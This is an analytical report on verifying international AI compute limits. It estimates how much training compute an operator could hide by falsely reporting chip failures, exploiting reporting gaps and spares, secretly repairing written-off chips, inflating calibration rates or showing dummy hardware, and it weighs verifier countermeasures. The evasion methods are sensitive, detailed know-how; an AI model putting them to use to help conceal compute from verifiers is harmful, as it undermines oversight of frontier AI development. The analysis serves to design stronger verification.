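An evader that diverts D chips a year for T years accumulates D × T² ÷ 2 chip-years of compute, so three years yield nine times as much as one. The three-year total of 1.7e26 FLOP exceeds the 1.27e26 FLOP that Shavit lists as the projected requirement for training a one-trillion-parameter model with DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe.

By the same formula, the evader taking 3,000 chips a year would reach the proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP after about 12 weeks, the 1e25 limit after about nine months, and the 1e27 limit after a little over seven years.

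These totals are slightly too high, because hidden chips fail too. If they fail at 6% a year and the evader can't replace them, the three-year total falls to about 1.6e26 FLOP. If the operator were instead prevented from buying replacements for its registered fleet, that fleet would shrink by 9% a year, as would the number of chips available for diversion, and the three-year total would again be about 1.6e26. However, having a smaller legitimate fleet might deter some operators more than the lost FLOP would.

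Whether the gap persists matters far more. A verifier could keep the accepted rate up to date by basing it on each year's reports if they were honest, but false reports would preserve the gap. If an evader with a true rate of 6% reports 9%, the verifier will accept 9% again the following year. The verifier could discover the mistake only from information that the evader doesn't control.

Random scatter accumulates more slowly, because good and bad years partly cancel. An evader that added 95 false reports every year would be 285 above the expected total after three years. The typical variation in a three-year total of 27,000 is only about 164, so the excess would gradually stand out. A base-rate gap produces no excess, because the reports match the verifier's expectation every year.

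### Smaller and larger fleets

The base-rate gap is a fixed share of the fleet, so it covers ten times as many chips in a fleet ten times as large. The scatter grows only with the square root of fleet size, so the same increase raises it by a factor of about 3.2. The table assumes, as before, an accepted rate of 9%, a true rate of 6% and H100s at 40% utilisation.

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
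|---|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted per year | 900 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Base-rate gap, chips per year | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Random scatter, chips per year | 30 | 95 | 300 |
| Gap divided by scatter | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| FLOP from the gap, first year | 1.9e24 | 1.9e25 | 1.9e26 |
| FLOP from the gap, three years | 1.7e25 | 1.7e26 | 1.7e27 |
| FLOP from one year's scatter, working a full year | 3.8e23 | 1.2e24 | 3.8e24 |

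Even the smallest of these fleets would exceed the 1e24 limit within its first year and 1e25 in three years. The largest would exceed every proposed limit in three years, including the 1e27 limit that seemed out of reach for the example fleet.

A million chips is a realistic number for a state. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. If all of those were H100s and the gap were three percentage points, a government that controlled them could divert about 34,000 a year and accumulate 1.9e27 FLOP in three years. The true mix of chips and any chips missing from the count would change that figure.

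Random variation in failure counts becomes less useful to an evader as the verifier counts larger groups of chips together. Suppose a government controls ten firms with 100,000 chips each. If the verifier judges every firm separately, each firm can add 95 false reports, and the government gains 950 chips. If the verifier pools the reports, the typical variation in the total is only 300, so 950 false reports would stand out more. Shavit suggests similar pooling for inspections, treating all provers as one so that firms can't hide a training run by each contributing a few chips.

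Pooling firms doesn't reduce the base-rate gap. Ten firms with a gap of 3,000 chips each have a combined gap of 30,000. More reports from the evader won't help either, because a larger sample of misleading reports only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input of the central case at a time. It leaves out fleet size because the verifier knows it from the chip registry.

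| Input changed | Value | Chips diverted per year | FLOP when they work a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | | 3,000 | 3.8e25 |
| True failure rate | 0.4% | 8,600 | 1.1e26 |
| | 1% | 8,000 | 1.0e26 |
| | 3.2% | 5,800 | 7.3e25 |
| | 8% | 1,000 | 1.3e25 |
| | 9% | 95, from scatter only | 1.2e24 |
| Utilisation | 32% | 3,000 | 3.0e25 |
| | 50% | 3,000 | 4.7e25 |
| | 100% | 3,000 | 9.5e25 |
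| Chip speed | Three times an H100 | 3,000 | 1.1e26 |

The low value for utilisation comes from GPT-4's training, during which OpenAI reported that its chips averaged 32% to 36%, according to *AIReSim* (2026). Shilov gives about 38% for Llama 3, so the assumed 40% is slightly above both figures. The 50% is an assumption about a well-tuned cluster, and the 100% is Shavit's deliberately cautious upper bound.

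A hidden cluster would probably not lose much time to breakdowns. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with ordinary methods, a training job on 100,000 chips would spend only 44% of its time making progress, because some part would fail every 18 minutes. A cluster of 3,000 chips fails far less often, and Borrill cites one that averaged 56.6 hours between failures at its best.

How the agreement counts FLOP could change the result by about as much as utilisation does. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 1e25 FLOP in theory but for which the chips perform 1.5e25. The 40% utilisation used here counts only useful operations, not repeated ones. If a limit covered both, the same 3,000 chips would use up more of it.

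The table uses Shavit's assumption of a future chip three times as fast as an H100. Faster chips increase the hidden compute and the fleet's legitimate output in the same proportion, so the evader still gets 3% of the fleet each year. But chip speed matters because limits set in FLOP stay fixed while chips improve. With a three-point gap, a fleet of 100,000 such chips would give the evader 5.7e25 FLOP in the first year and 5.1e26 FLOP over three years.

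A new generation can also change the failure rate. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory. But newer chips are better at containing such errors, so that a fault stops a program without disabling the hardware. Errors could therefore rise from one generation to the next while permanent failures stayed level or fell. If a verifier raised its accepted rate of permanent failures in proportion to the errors, it would widen the gap between the accepted rate and the actual one.

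Varying either utilisation or chip speed across the values in the table changes the result about threefold, while varying the true failure rate changes it about ninetyfold, from 1.2e24 to 1.1e26 FLOP. The true failure rate is also the hardest of the three for a verifier to check, since Nvidia publishes its chips' speeds and a cautious verifier can assume full utilisation.

In the example fleet, each percentage point by which the accepted failure rate exceeds the true rate lets the evader divert 1,000 chips a year, enough for 1.3e25 FLOP in a full year of work. To keep one year's diverted chips from reaching 1e25 FLOP in a full year, the verifier would have to set the accepted rate within 0.8 points of the true rate. If the evader can keep diverting chips for three years, the tolerance shrinks to 0.18 points. With a limit of 1e24 FLOP over the same three years, the tolerance would be about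 0.02 points, or 18 chips a year, which is well within the random variation in failures.

Public data are far less precise than that. The replacement counts from Delta's H100s and Lablup's B200s are consistent with any rate from 0.2% to 2.7%. On the example fleet, an error that large would be up to 2,500 chips a year, almost as many as the central estimate. That figure doesn't account for the possibility that the evader's chips fail at a different rate from those two fleets.

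## How much compute could be used while chips are only temporarily silent?

Even a verifier that knew the permanent failure rate exactly would lose sight of some chips every day, because chips also go silent and come back. The number missing at any moment depends on how often this happens and how long it lasts:

silent chips = N × gaps per chip per year × average gap length in years

Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the example fleet has two one-day gaps a year. Then 100,000 × 2 × (1 ÷ 365) ≈ 548 chips are silent at any time. Different chips are silent each day, but the number stays about the same. If all of them were secretly working, they would perform about 6.9e24 FLOP a year, or about seven times the strictest proposed limit. Their number doesn't grow each year as it would with permanently diverted chips, so three years yield three times as much compute as one year, rather than nine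 times.

On the Delta supercomputer, Cui and colleagues report one critical error per H100 server every 292 hours and an average of 2.2 hours to return the server to service. (The 0.3 hours given earlier comes from a different version of the study.) That makes 30 gaps and 66 hours of silence per server a year, or about 750 silent chips in the example fleet, close to the middle estimate given earlier. The true number is probably lower, because Delta lost only 5,700 of the roughly 2.8 million server-hours in the study to GPU downtime. At that rate, only 200 chips would be silent.

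Chips that are really down do no work, so the evader gains only the silence it adds:

hidden chips = N × (reported silence − real downtime), both in years per chip per year

If real faults stop each chip for 66 hours a year and the evader reports 132 hours, the hidden 66 hours per chip give it the work of 750 chips, or 9.5e24 FLOP a year.

### Longer gaps, or more of them

Prolonging a real outage is easier than faking one, because the fault did happen and only the repair time is false. At the failure rates of Meta's two research clusters, each extra day the evader adds to every outage hides another 230 to 650 chips, which provide 2.9e24 to 8.2e24 FLOP a year.

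A verifier would struggle to call an extra day of silence suspicious. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a training job that hung for no obvious reason. Software removed six machines from the job, and engineers needed several days of stress tests to find that two had defective chips and the other four were healthy. ByteDance deliberately removes whole groups of machines, because finding the one or two bad machines in a group of eight takes longer than replacing all eight.

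The company did this 24 times in about four months of training on 9,600 chips. If each removal took six or seven healthy machines out of use for three days (the duration is a guess), about 0.3% of the chips were healthy but out of use at any moment. In the example fleet, that would be about 325 chips.

Inventing additional gaps is riskier, because most real errors leave a log entry and a false error would need one too. Some real failures leave no entry, however. In the conference version of their study, Cui and colleagues count nine times when an H100 server locked up before the driver could record an error. That is about 0.15 per server per year, or five a day in the example fleet. An evader that doubled the number of these lockups and kept each server out for a day would gain only 40 chips at any one time, or 5e23 FLOP a year.

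### The reporting interval

If chips report once a day, a chip that misses one report could have been silent for anywhere from a moment to nearly two days, because the gap could have begun just after the previous report and ended just before the next one. The verifier's uncertainty about the length of each gap therefore grows in proportion to the reporting interval.

The table assumes that every chip misses one report a month and that the evader uses all the time between the reports before and after the missed one. This gives an upper limit, because some of that time would really be downtime.

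| Reporting interval | Longest silence with one missed report | Hidden chips in the example fleet | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 23 | 2.9e23 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 270 | 3.5e24 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 6,600 | 8.3e25 |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 46,000 | 5.8e26 |

An outage shorter than the interval between reports may go undetected. With daily reports, a 2.2-hour outage would cause a missed report only about one time in eleven. If a report covers only the chip's identity and its condition at that moment, the chip could also do undeclared work all day and still report on time. The evader would then not need hardware faults as cover, and the verifier would depend entirely on its other checks of what the chips were doing.

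Frequent reports look technically feasible. ByteDance's monitoring software checks network parts every 30 seconds and chips every 10 seconds, without adding any work to the chips. But it waits for repeated network alerts before removing a machine, because many network faults clear up by themselves. A verifier that received reports every few seconds would see those harmless interruptions too, so it would need a similar tolerance.

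A running total of activity would help more than a shorter interval between reports. If each chip counted all the operations it had ever performed and signed that count in every report, the difference between two reports would show how much the chip did in between, however long the silence. If an operator declared a chip broken for a day but its count rose by 3.5e19 operations in that time, the chip must have been working at full speed.

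Operators already keep similar records. Delta logs the utilisation of every chip once a minute, though with software that the operator runs and could alter. A counter would have to be on the chip and survive resets and repairs. It would measure only the amount of work, so the verifier would still have to compare the total with the jobs the operator had declared. A chip that kept training through a network failure would also return with a higher count, even if the operator was honest. The verifier could not read the counter on a chip that never came back, so the counter would not help against false reports of permanent failure.

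### Training on chips that come and go

The 548 silent chips in the first example would fill about 68 servers. Training one model on all of them would require them to be available at the same time. Kokolis and colleagues describe how Meta's scheduler assigns all of a job's servers at once, and how a single failure can force it to assign the whole job again.

With one-day gaps, one of the 68 servers has to return to normal duty every 21 minutes, and a newly silent one takes its place. At each change, the job must save its state, load it onto the new set of servers and restart. Kokolis and colleagues put a save at about 5 minutes and a restart at 5 to 20 minutes, so each change would pause the job for 10 to 25 minutes. ByteDance's much faster system saves the job's state almost without stopping and typically restarts within two minutes of locating a hardware fault.

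The next table shows the share of time left for training. In every row, 548 chips are silent at any moment, but the gaps get longer and rarer from one row to the next.

| Gap length | Gaps per chip per year | One server leaves every | Training time with 25-minute pauses | With 10-minute pauses | With 2-minute pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 22 | 2 minutes | None | None | None |
| 1 day | 2 | 21 minutes | None | 52% | 90% |
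| 1 week | 0.3 | 2.5 hours | 83% | 93% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0.07 | 10.5 hours | 96% | 98% | Over 99% |

Gaps as short as Delta's average repair time are useless for a job of this size, even with the best published methods. Gaps of a week or more are nearly as useful as having the chips permanently. But a verifier has more reason to ask about a server that is silent for a month, and more time to visit it.

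An evader could avoid the constant turnover by repeatedly silencing the same 68 servers. That wouldn't necessarily look odd, because real faults also cluster on a few machines. In Lablup's B200 fleet, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times the operators kept a server out of a training job. But reusing the same servers would leave the verifier with only 68 machines to inspect, instead of a different set every day.

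The silent servers also have to exchange results quickly. In Meta's clusters, 20 servers form a group with its own fast connections, and traffic between groups goes through another layer of switches. The example fleet would have 625 such groups, so if 68 servers were silenced at random, most of them would each be the only silent one in its group. They could still train together if they were in one data centre, but supposedly dead servers would be sending heavy traffic across the centre's main switches, where network monitoring might record it. If they were in several data centres, the evader would also have to deal with the difficulty of training across separate sites.

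One slow server also holds up all the rest. Lablup cites a study of jobs with 512 to 1,024 chips, about the size of this one, in which 59% ran into slow machines and finished 35% late on average. Those jobs ran on ordinary clusters, and servers an evader picked for their plausible fault histories would hardly do better.

### Gaps that begin together

The evader could also silence all 68 servers at the same moment, train for a day, and return them together. This removes the turnover but creates a pattern that independent faults almost never produce.

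ByteDance relies on that independence when deciding how many replacement machines to keep ready. Its engineers found that failures usually hit single machines and that simultaneous failures are extremely rare. They estimate the chance that a machine fails on a given day, then use the binomial distribution (the mathematics of repeated coin tosses) to calculate the number of failures that a job will exceed only 1% of the time. For a job on 1,024 machines, that number is four.

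A verifier can use the same reasoning. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, the example fleet would lose three or four servers in an average hour, and more than eight in less than 1% of hours. Chance would not explain the loss of 68 servers within an hour.

A shared fault could silence many chips at once. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* considers a failed network switch that takes out 32 machines together, and gives such extreme cases a probability below 1%. An evader that had a real switch failure, or claimed one, could account for 32 silent servers, which in the example fleet hold 256 chips. In one day those chips could perform 8.8e21 FLOP. The evader would need about 113 such days to reach 1e24 FLOP. That would take more than a year even with two one-day switch failures a week, and failures that frequent would attract attention.

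### Many small jobs instead of one large one

Most of these obstacles disappear if each silent server runs its own job. Such a job doesn't depend on a fast network or on other servers, and it rarely fails. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on eight chips ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, compared with 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips. Over a one-day gap, starting up and saving would take less than 2% of a single-server job's time, so the evader could use almost all of the 6.9e24 FLOP a year.

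But the evader would get this compute in small pieces. One server provides 2.8e20 FLOP in a day, and would need 36 days to reach even the strictest proposed monitoring threshold of 1e22. Pieces that small aren't enough to train a large model, but they are enough for real research. On Meta's clusters, over 90% of jobs used less than one server, and many of these were for development or for evaluating finished models. Scattered silent time would therefore do little damage to an agreement that only limited the size of training runs, but would matter more under one that also restricted research into better training methods.

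Some small jobs can contribute to large runs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trial answers and learns from the successful ones, and separate servers can generate those answers. Silent servers could generate answers for a larger run elsewhere, which would then use more compute in total than its operator declared.

### Spare chips

Operators that expect failures keep spare chips ready, and if those spares don't have to report, they are a second group of silent chips. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 of Delta's H100s. The operator would need 31 extra chips, or 5%, to keep the job available 99.9% of the time if recovery from each failure took 2.2 hours. If recovery took five minutes, 2% would be enough. An earlier version of the study gave a range of 5% to 20%.

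Lablup's fleet had three spare servers for 60 in use, which is also 5%. ByteDance gets by with far fewer.

| Basis for the number of spares | Spares as a share of the fleet | Chips in the example fleet | FLOP per year if all worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, job on 1,024 machines | 0.4% | 390 | 4.9e24 |
| Cui and colleagues, 5-minute recovery | 2% | 2,000 | 2.5e25 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2.2-hour recovery; Lablup | 5% | 5,000 | 6.3e25 |
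| Cui and colleagues, top of the earlier range | 20% | 20,000 | 2.5e26 |

Spares would be much more useful to an evader than gaps. They are free at the same time, can be placed in neighbouring racks on one fast network, and stay available for months. The evader also doesn't have to report a false failure to use them. At Delta's estimated downtime, about 750 of 5,000 spares would be replacing broken chips at any moment. The remaining 4,250 could reach 1e24 FLOP in a week and 1e25 in about ten weeks.

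A fleet as large as the example also shouldn't need 5% spares, because random variation is proportionally smaller in a large fleet. The binomial method gives 24 spare chips for Delta's 152 H100 servers, somewhat below the 31 from the simulation, and about 1,000, or 1%, for the example fleet. The operator could argue for more, since one switch failure can disable many servers and a spare in one building can't help a job in another. But a verifier that copied the 5% from Delta's 608-chip system might allow 4,000 chips too many, which is more than the central estimate of 3,000 chips a year falsely reported as permanently failed.

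A spare server that is running jobs does not by itself prove that the operator is hiding compute. *AIReSim* models clusters in which spare servers run other jobs until they are needed for training. ByteDance's spares stay in a low-power sleep state but regularly check with the control software to see whether they are needed. Since they already contact the operator's system, there seems to be little technical reason to exempt them from reporting to a verifier.

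The simplest rule would be to list spares in the chip registry and hold them to the same reporting schedule as other chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count a data centre's chips by their unique identifiers, which would cover spares, and compare the site's power draw with what those chips should need. Baker and colleagues also mention offline licensing as a way to disable undeclared machines, since a server would run only with a valid licence. A verifier could withhold each spare's licence until the operator named the failed server it was replacing.

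## What could an evader gain from failures that are real?

False reports of dead chips raise the operator's failure count, so a verifier that knew the true failure rate could notice the excess. An operator can avoid this by reporting only chips that have really failed. It might then secretly repair some of them, or break chips on purpose because the failures themselves are useful.

### Repairing chips that have been written off

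Suppose a chip fails in March, the operator truthfully reports the failure, and the registry lists the chip as dead. In June a technician gets it working again, and the operator puts it to work without telling anyone. However many chips the operator revives this way, its reported failure rate never exceeds the true rate, so no test of failure counts can detect the revived chips.

If 30% of the example fleet's 9,000 accepted failures were real and repairable, 2,700 chips a year would be repaired and used outside the registry. In a full year they would perform 3.4e25 FLOP, nearly as much as the 3,000 falsely reported chips in the central estimate. The evader would gain these chips even if the verifier had set the accepted failure rate exactly right, in which case random scatter alone would yield only 95 chips a year.

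The 30% is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published the share of failed AI chips that can be repaired. The next table varies that share and the number of real failures. Each cell gives the number of chips returning per year and the FLOP they would perform in a full year.

| Real failures per year | 10% repairable | 30% repairable | 60% repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 chips, 1.3e24 | 300 chips, 3.8e24 | 600 chips, 7.6e24 |
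| 6,000 | 600 chips, 7.6e24 | 1,800 chips, 2.3e25 | 3,600 chips, 4.5e25 |
| 9,000 | 900 chips, 1.1e25 | 2,700 chips, 3.4e25 | 5,400 chips, 6.8e25 |

An evader can combine repairs with false reports:

hidden chips per year = N × (accepted rate − true rate) + N × true rate × repairable share

With an accepted rate of 9%, a true rate of 6% and the assumed 30%, the total is 3,000 + 1,800 = 4,800 chips a year.

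Companies already repair these chips, even where the manufacturer gives no help. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair AI chips US law bars Nvidia from selling or servicing there. One company says it repairs up to 500 a month, and another says it can repair 200. If both figures are right, together they could repair 8,400 chips a year, almost as many as the example fleet's accepted failures.

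The larger company charges $1,400 to $2,800 to repair a chip, so repairing 2,700 chips would cost an evader $4 million to $8 million. Buying new ones would cost about $84 million at the 2025 cluster price of roughly $31,000 per H100, and under a strict agreement every new chip would be registered. An Nvidia spokesperson told the reporters that using restricted chips without official support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the repair companies' customers evidently find it worthwhile.

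None of this shows what share of failed chips can be repaired, because the companies report how many chips they fix but not how many they turn away. Their work also includes replacing fans and repairing circuit boards, which is easier than repairing a damaged processor.

The repairable share of discarded chips also depends on how readily the operator gives up on a chip. If Delta's staff had written off an H100 after each of the 24 serious memory faults, instead of after two of them, about nine in ten of the discarded chips would have been usable. Cui and colleagues also describe a memory error that persisted for 17 days during testing because no monitoring alerted anyone to reset the chip. An operator could have presented the log of that error as evidence that the chip was beyond repair. An evader might therefore write chips off early, citing real faults and real logs, and keep a much larger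 repairable share than an honest operator would.

Some failed chips might be worth using without a full repair. A chip that can no longer exchange data quickly with other chips may still calculate correctly, and one with damaged memory may run smaller jobs. If another 10% of the 9,000 failed chips could run at half speed, they would add as much computing power as 450 healthy ones. Such chips would suit small independent jobs better than a large training run.

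BNN Bloomberg reports that outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. If Nvidia requires the old chip back, an evader would have to forgo the free replacement to keep a failed chip, and a large operator that made few warranty claims would look odd.

Honest operators repair chips too, and an agreement could require them to re-register the repaired ones. If most operators repaired and re-registered a third of their failed chips and one re-registered none, the verifier would have a reason to ask why, but that operator could answer that it doesn't repair chips. To rule out secret repairs, the verifier would have to take custody of the failed chips or see them destroyed.

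### Why break a working chip?

An operator that destroys a chip and reports the failure has lost that chip and gained no cover for hiding another. Deliberate destruction can help only if the failure is useful in some other way, such as raising the accepted failure rate, giving inspectors something to look at, or explaining why many chips stopped responding at the same time.

There seems to be no public case of an operator breaking its own AI chips, or causing an outage, to hide computing. No agreement of this kind exists yet, so no one has had this reason to try. The nearest precedents come from electricity markets and export controls.

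### Raising the accepted rate during calibration

An agreement might set each fleet's accepted rate by counting its failures for a year before the limits take effect. Suppose 9,000 of the example fleet's chips fail in that year and the operator destroys 2,000 more. The verifier counts 11,000 failures and sets the rate at 11%. In every later year, the operator can withdraw 2,000 working chips and still report no more failures than the verifier expects. The extra 2,000 wouldn't stand out in that first year, because the verifier would have no accepted rate to compare them with.

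This reduces the operator's monitored compute, because the destroyed chips are permanently lost and the chips it withdraws later stop doing declared work. The table assumes that chips leave evenly through each year, that the operator doesn't replace them, and that the fleet otherwise stays near 100,000 chips.

| Years after calibration | Hidden chip-years gained | Hidden FLOP | Monitored chip-years lost | Lost per one gained |
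|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3e25 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 5.0e25 | 9,000 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 1.1e26 | 16,000 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 3.2e26 | 36,000 | 1.4 |

After T years, the ratio in the last column is ((T + 1) ÷ T)², because the operator removes 2,000 chips a year for T + 1 years but gets no work from those it destroyed in the first year. The ratio falls towards one as T grows but never reaches it, so an operator that only wants as much computing as possible should leave its chips alone.

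Over three years, the exchange is worthwhile only if the evader values a hidden chip-year at least 1.8 times as much as a monitored one. A company that makes its money from declared work might well refuse. A government set on a forbidden training run would probably accept, because it can't do that run on monitored compute, and the 16,000 lost chip-years are only 4% of what the fleet would have produced. If the operator can buy registered replacements, its main cost would be the roughly $62 million needed to replace the 2,000 destroyed chips at the price above.

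But it would usually be cheaper for an evader to withdraw 2,000 working chips during the calibration year and report them as dead. This raises the accepted rate just as much, and the evader keeps the chips. Destroying them makes sense only if the verifier examines failed chips during calibration, while the later withdrawals work only if it has stopped doing so. The scheme therefore depends on checks being relaxed after calibration.

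Two paper mills in Maine manipulated a calibration period in this way, though with electricity. New England's grid operator paid large customers to use less power than normal, and it measured their normal use over five working days. According to the US energy regulator's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (FERC, 2013), the Rumford mill normally generated nearly all its own electricity. During those five days in July 2007, it turned its generator down and spent about $120,000 on grid power. It then went back to normal and collected $2.84 million over six months for reductions it never made.

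FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes a second mill, where spending $10,000 brought in $379,000. Both mills admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

The mills could collect for so long because their baselines hardly moved. The programme updated each customer's baseline from recent use but left out days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. By making a low offer almost every working day, the mills kept nearly all their normal days out of the calculation. In February 2008 the grid operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, and the second mill's offers immediately stopped succeeding. An accepted failure rate that stayed fixed after the first year would have the same weakness. Updating it from self-reported failures wouldn't help, because an evader would keep reporting 11%.

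The grid operator's market monitors noticed the pattern and referred it to the regulator. FERC set a $10 million penalty for Rumford on top of repayment. But the company was bankrupt, and FERC accepted about $3.04 million in total, only $200,000 more than the mill had received.

Chips are a much less attractive investment than five days of grid power. Rumford expected to recover its outlay within a week, but the operator in the example destroys chips for a year before it gains anything.

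### Calibrating on other fleets

A verifier can weaken the scheme by basing the accepted rate on many operators. Suppose it averages ten fleets of equal size, including the evader's. Destroying 2,000 chips then raises the rate by only 0.2 percentage points, enough to hide 200 withdrawals a year. After three years the evader has gained 900 hidden chip-years and lost 7,900 monitored ones, or 8.8 for every one gained. If the verifier leaves the evader's fleet out of the average, destroying chips doesn't affect the rate.

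This works less well if one government controls several of the fleets, since it could have all of them destroy chips. It also brings back the base-rate gap for any evader whose chips fail less often than other operators' chips. The verifier could instead apply the lower of the fleet's own rate and the other fleets' rate. An evader would then gain nothing by raising its own rate above the others', but an honest operator with a bad batch of chips, like Titan's, would need a way to request an exception.

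A longer calibration period would also make the operator lose more monitored computing for each chip it hides. If calibration lasted three years, the operator would have to destroy 2,000 chips each year to keep the average failure rate two percentage points too high. Three years after calibration ended, it would have lost four monitored chip-years for each hidden one, instead of 1.8. The verifier could also use failure records from before the negotiations began, when operators had no reason to inflate them, if it could trust that nobody had altered them since.

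### Broken chips to show inspectors

If inspectors want to see every failed chip, an evader needs a broken chip to show for each working one it has withdrawn. Breaking another registered chip doesn't help, because the evader would then have two chips to account for and only one broken chip to show.

An evader gains from real failures only if inspectors accept a substitute for the hidden chip. They might be shown the same broken chip twice under different names, or accept an old model in place of a new one. If one broken chip explains two absences, the operator has destroyed one chip and hidden another, giving up two monitored chip-years for each hidden chip-year. An unregistered piece of scrap or a convincing replica could also explain an absence, without the operator giving up any monitored compute.

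US prosecutors describe a fraud that relied on replicas. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 indictment over servers with restricted Nvidia chips. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of these servers from a US manufacturer. The indictment alleges that the defendants sent servers on to China and replaced them with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers for inspections, with matching labels and serial-number stickers. Some of the dummies they set out for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 allegedly reappeared at a US Department of Commerce inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December.

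One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

The case involved export controls, and nobody had claimed that the servers were broken. But it suggests that an evader that needed hardware to show inspectors would build or buy a fake before sacrificing a working chip. It also suggests that some inspections involve little checking. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, reports an allegation that one auditor was away enjoying paid entertainment while Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummy servers.

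Tying each registry entry to the processor itself, rather than to a sticker, a server case or a photograph, would stop an operator from showing more broken chips than had really failed, because each would count only once. Since a dead chip can't send an attestation, inspectors would need a physical mark that they could read without switching the chip on and that nobody could copy or move. Even a perfect mark wouldn't stop an operator from repairing a chip after the inspector had left.

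### An outage that silences everything

A shared outage hides temporary use far better than scattered faults do, because all the chips that stop reporting can work on one training run. If the whole example fleet stopped reporting for a day but kept working, it could perform up to 3.5e24 FLOP unobserved. Seven hours would be enough to reach the strictest proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP.

Real outages of this kind aren't rare. Cui and colleagues count eight system-wide outages on Delta in 855 days, or about one every 15 weeks. Network problems caused three, the file system two, and maintenance two. The other came from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None came from an error in an AI chip, so a verifier that studied only chip failures couldn't estimate how often to expect these outages.

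A network failure is more useful to an evader than a power failure, because it can stop the reports while the chips keep running. If the example fleet had network outages as often as Delta, about 1.3 a year, and each lasted a day (an assumption), the evader could hide up to 4.4e24 FLOP of work a year. An evader that caused the outages itself could choose when they happened and how long they lasted. It would lose one monitored chip-hour for each hidden one, but it wouldn't have to destroy any chips.

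But each outage is a single large event, so the verifier can investigate every one. Three or four inquiries a year at each site is much less work than examining thousands of failed chips. Power companies, network providers and weather services could often confirm what had happened. If the evader had cut its own network, though, the inquiry would find a real fault, so the verifier would also need to know what the chips did during the outage. The chips come back afterwards, so if each one kept a tamper-proof running total of its operations, the verifier could use that to find out.

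A disaster that destroys chips is harder to investigate. If a fire really ruined 1,000 chips, the operator could claim it ruined 3,000 and keep the other 2,000. Shavit would have the verifier investigate such a case, because the remains may be impossible to identify. An evader could use the excuse only once or twice before the fires became suspicious.

### What each method costs

The next table compares how much monitored compute an evader gives up per unit of hidden compute. The calibration figures cover the three years after the rate is set.

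| Method | Monitored compute lost per unit hidden | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing written-off chips | None | The operator keeps its failed chips |
| Reporting working chips as dead | 1 | The accepted rate is too high, and nobody examines failed chips |
| Working through a network outage | 1 | Nobody checks what the chips did |
| Destroying chips in a one-year calibration | 1.8 | The rate comes from the operator's own fleet |
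| Showing one broken chip twice | 2 | Inspectors can't identify the processor |
| Destroying chips in a three-year calibration | 4 | The rate comes from the operator's own fleet |
| Destroying chips when the rate is an average of ten fleets | 8.8 | The other nine fleets are honest |

Repairing a failed chip doesn't reduce the evader's monitored compute, because the chip had already left the declared fleet when it failed. The evader pays only for the repair and perhaps forgoes a warranty replacement. It would have little reason to destroy working chips until it had used up the repairable ones. At the assumed 30%, the example fleet would supply up to 2,700 repairable chips a year.

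## Could the diverted chips be used without being noticed?

The totals so far count each chip as training from the day it disappears from the registry. But an H100 needs a server, electricity, cooling, a fast network and somebody to fix things when they break. All of this takes money and time, and some of it could give the evader away.

### What 3,000 loose chips need

The central estimate of 3,000 diverted chips a year would fill 375 servers of eight chips each. If the operator reports whole servers as lost, the chips come with the rest of the server, but if it reports single chips, it has to find 375 servers to put them in. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices an H100 at $25,000 and assumes that the rest of the servers and the network cost about as much again. At those prices, the 3,000 chips would need about $76 million of other equipment.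 The cluster price used earlier, about $31,000 per chip with everything included, would leave only about $19 million for that equipment after subtracting the price of the chips.

The chips also have to sit close together. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres and the usual optical ones about 50, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The paper cites a design that links 8,192 chips through 292 switches. At that ratio, 3,000 chips would need a little over 100 switches.

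Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers ask data-centre suppliers for their records, since a data centre contains many specialised parts besides its chips. A small firm that bought 375 servers with no chips in them would look suspicious. But the operator in the example runs 12,500 servers and buys parts all the time, so an extra 3% might not stand out.

Estimates of the power needed to run 3,000 chips range from about 3 to 4.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kW per H100, which gives the low estimate. The figure that Scher and Thiergart use implies 3.9 MW. Teague and colleagues count the servers and switches in full and estimate about 150 MW for 100,000 chips, which gives the high estimate.

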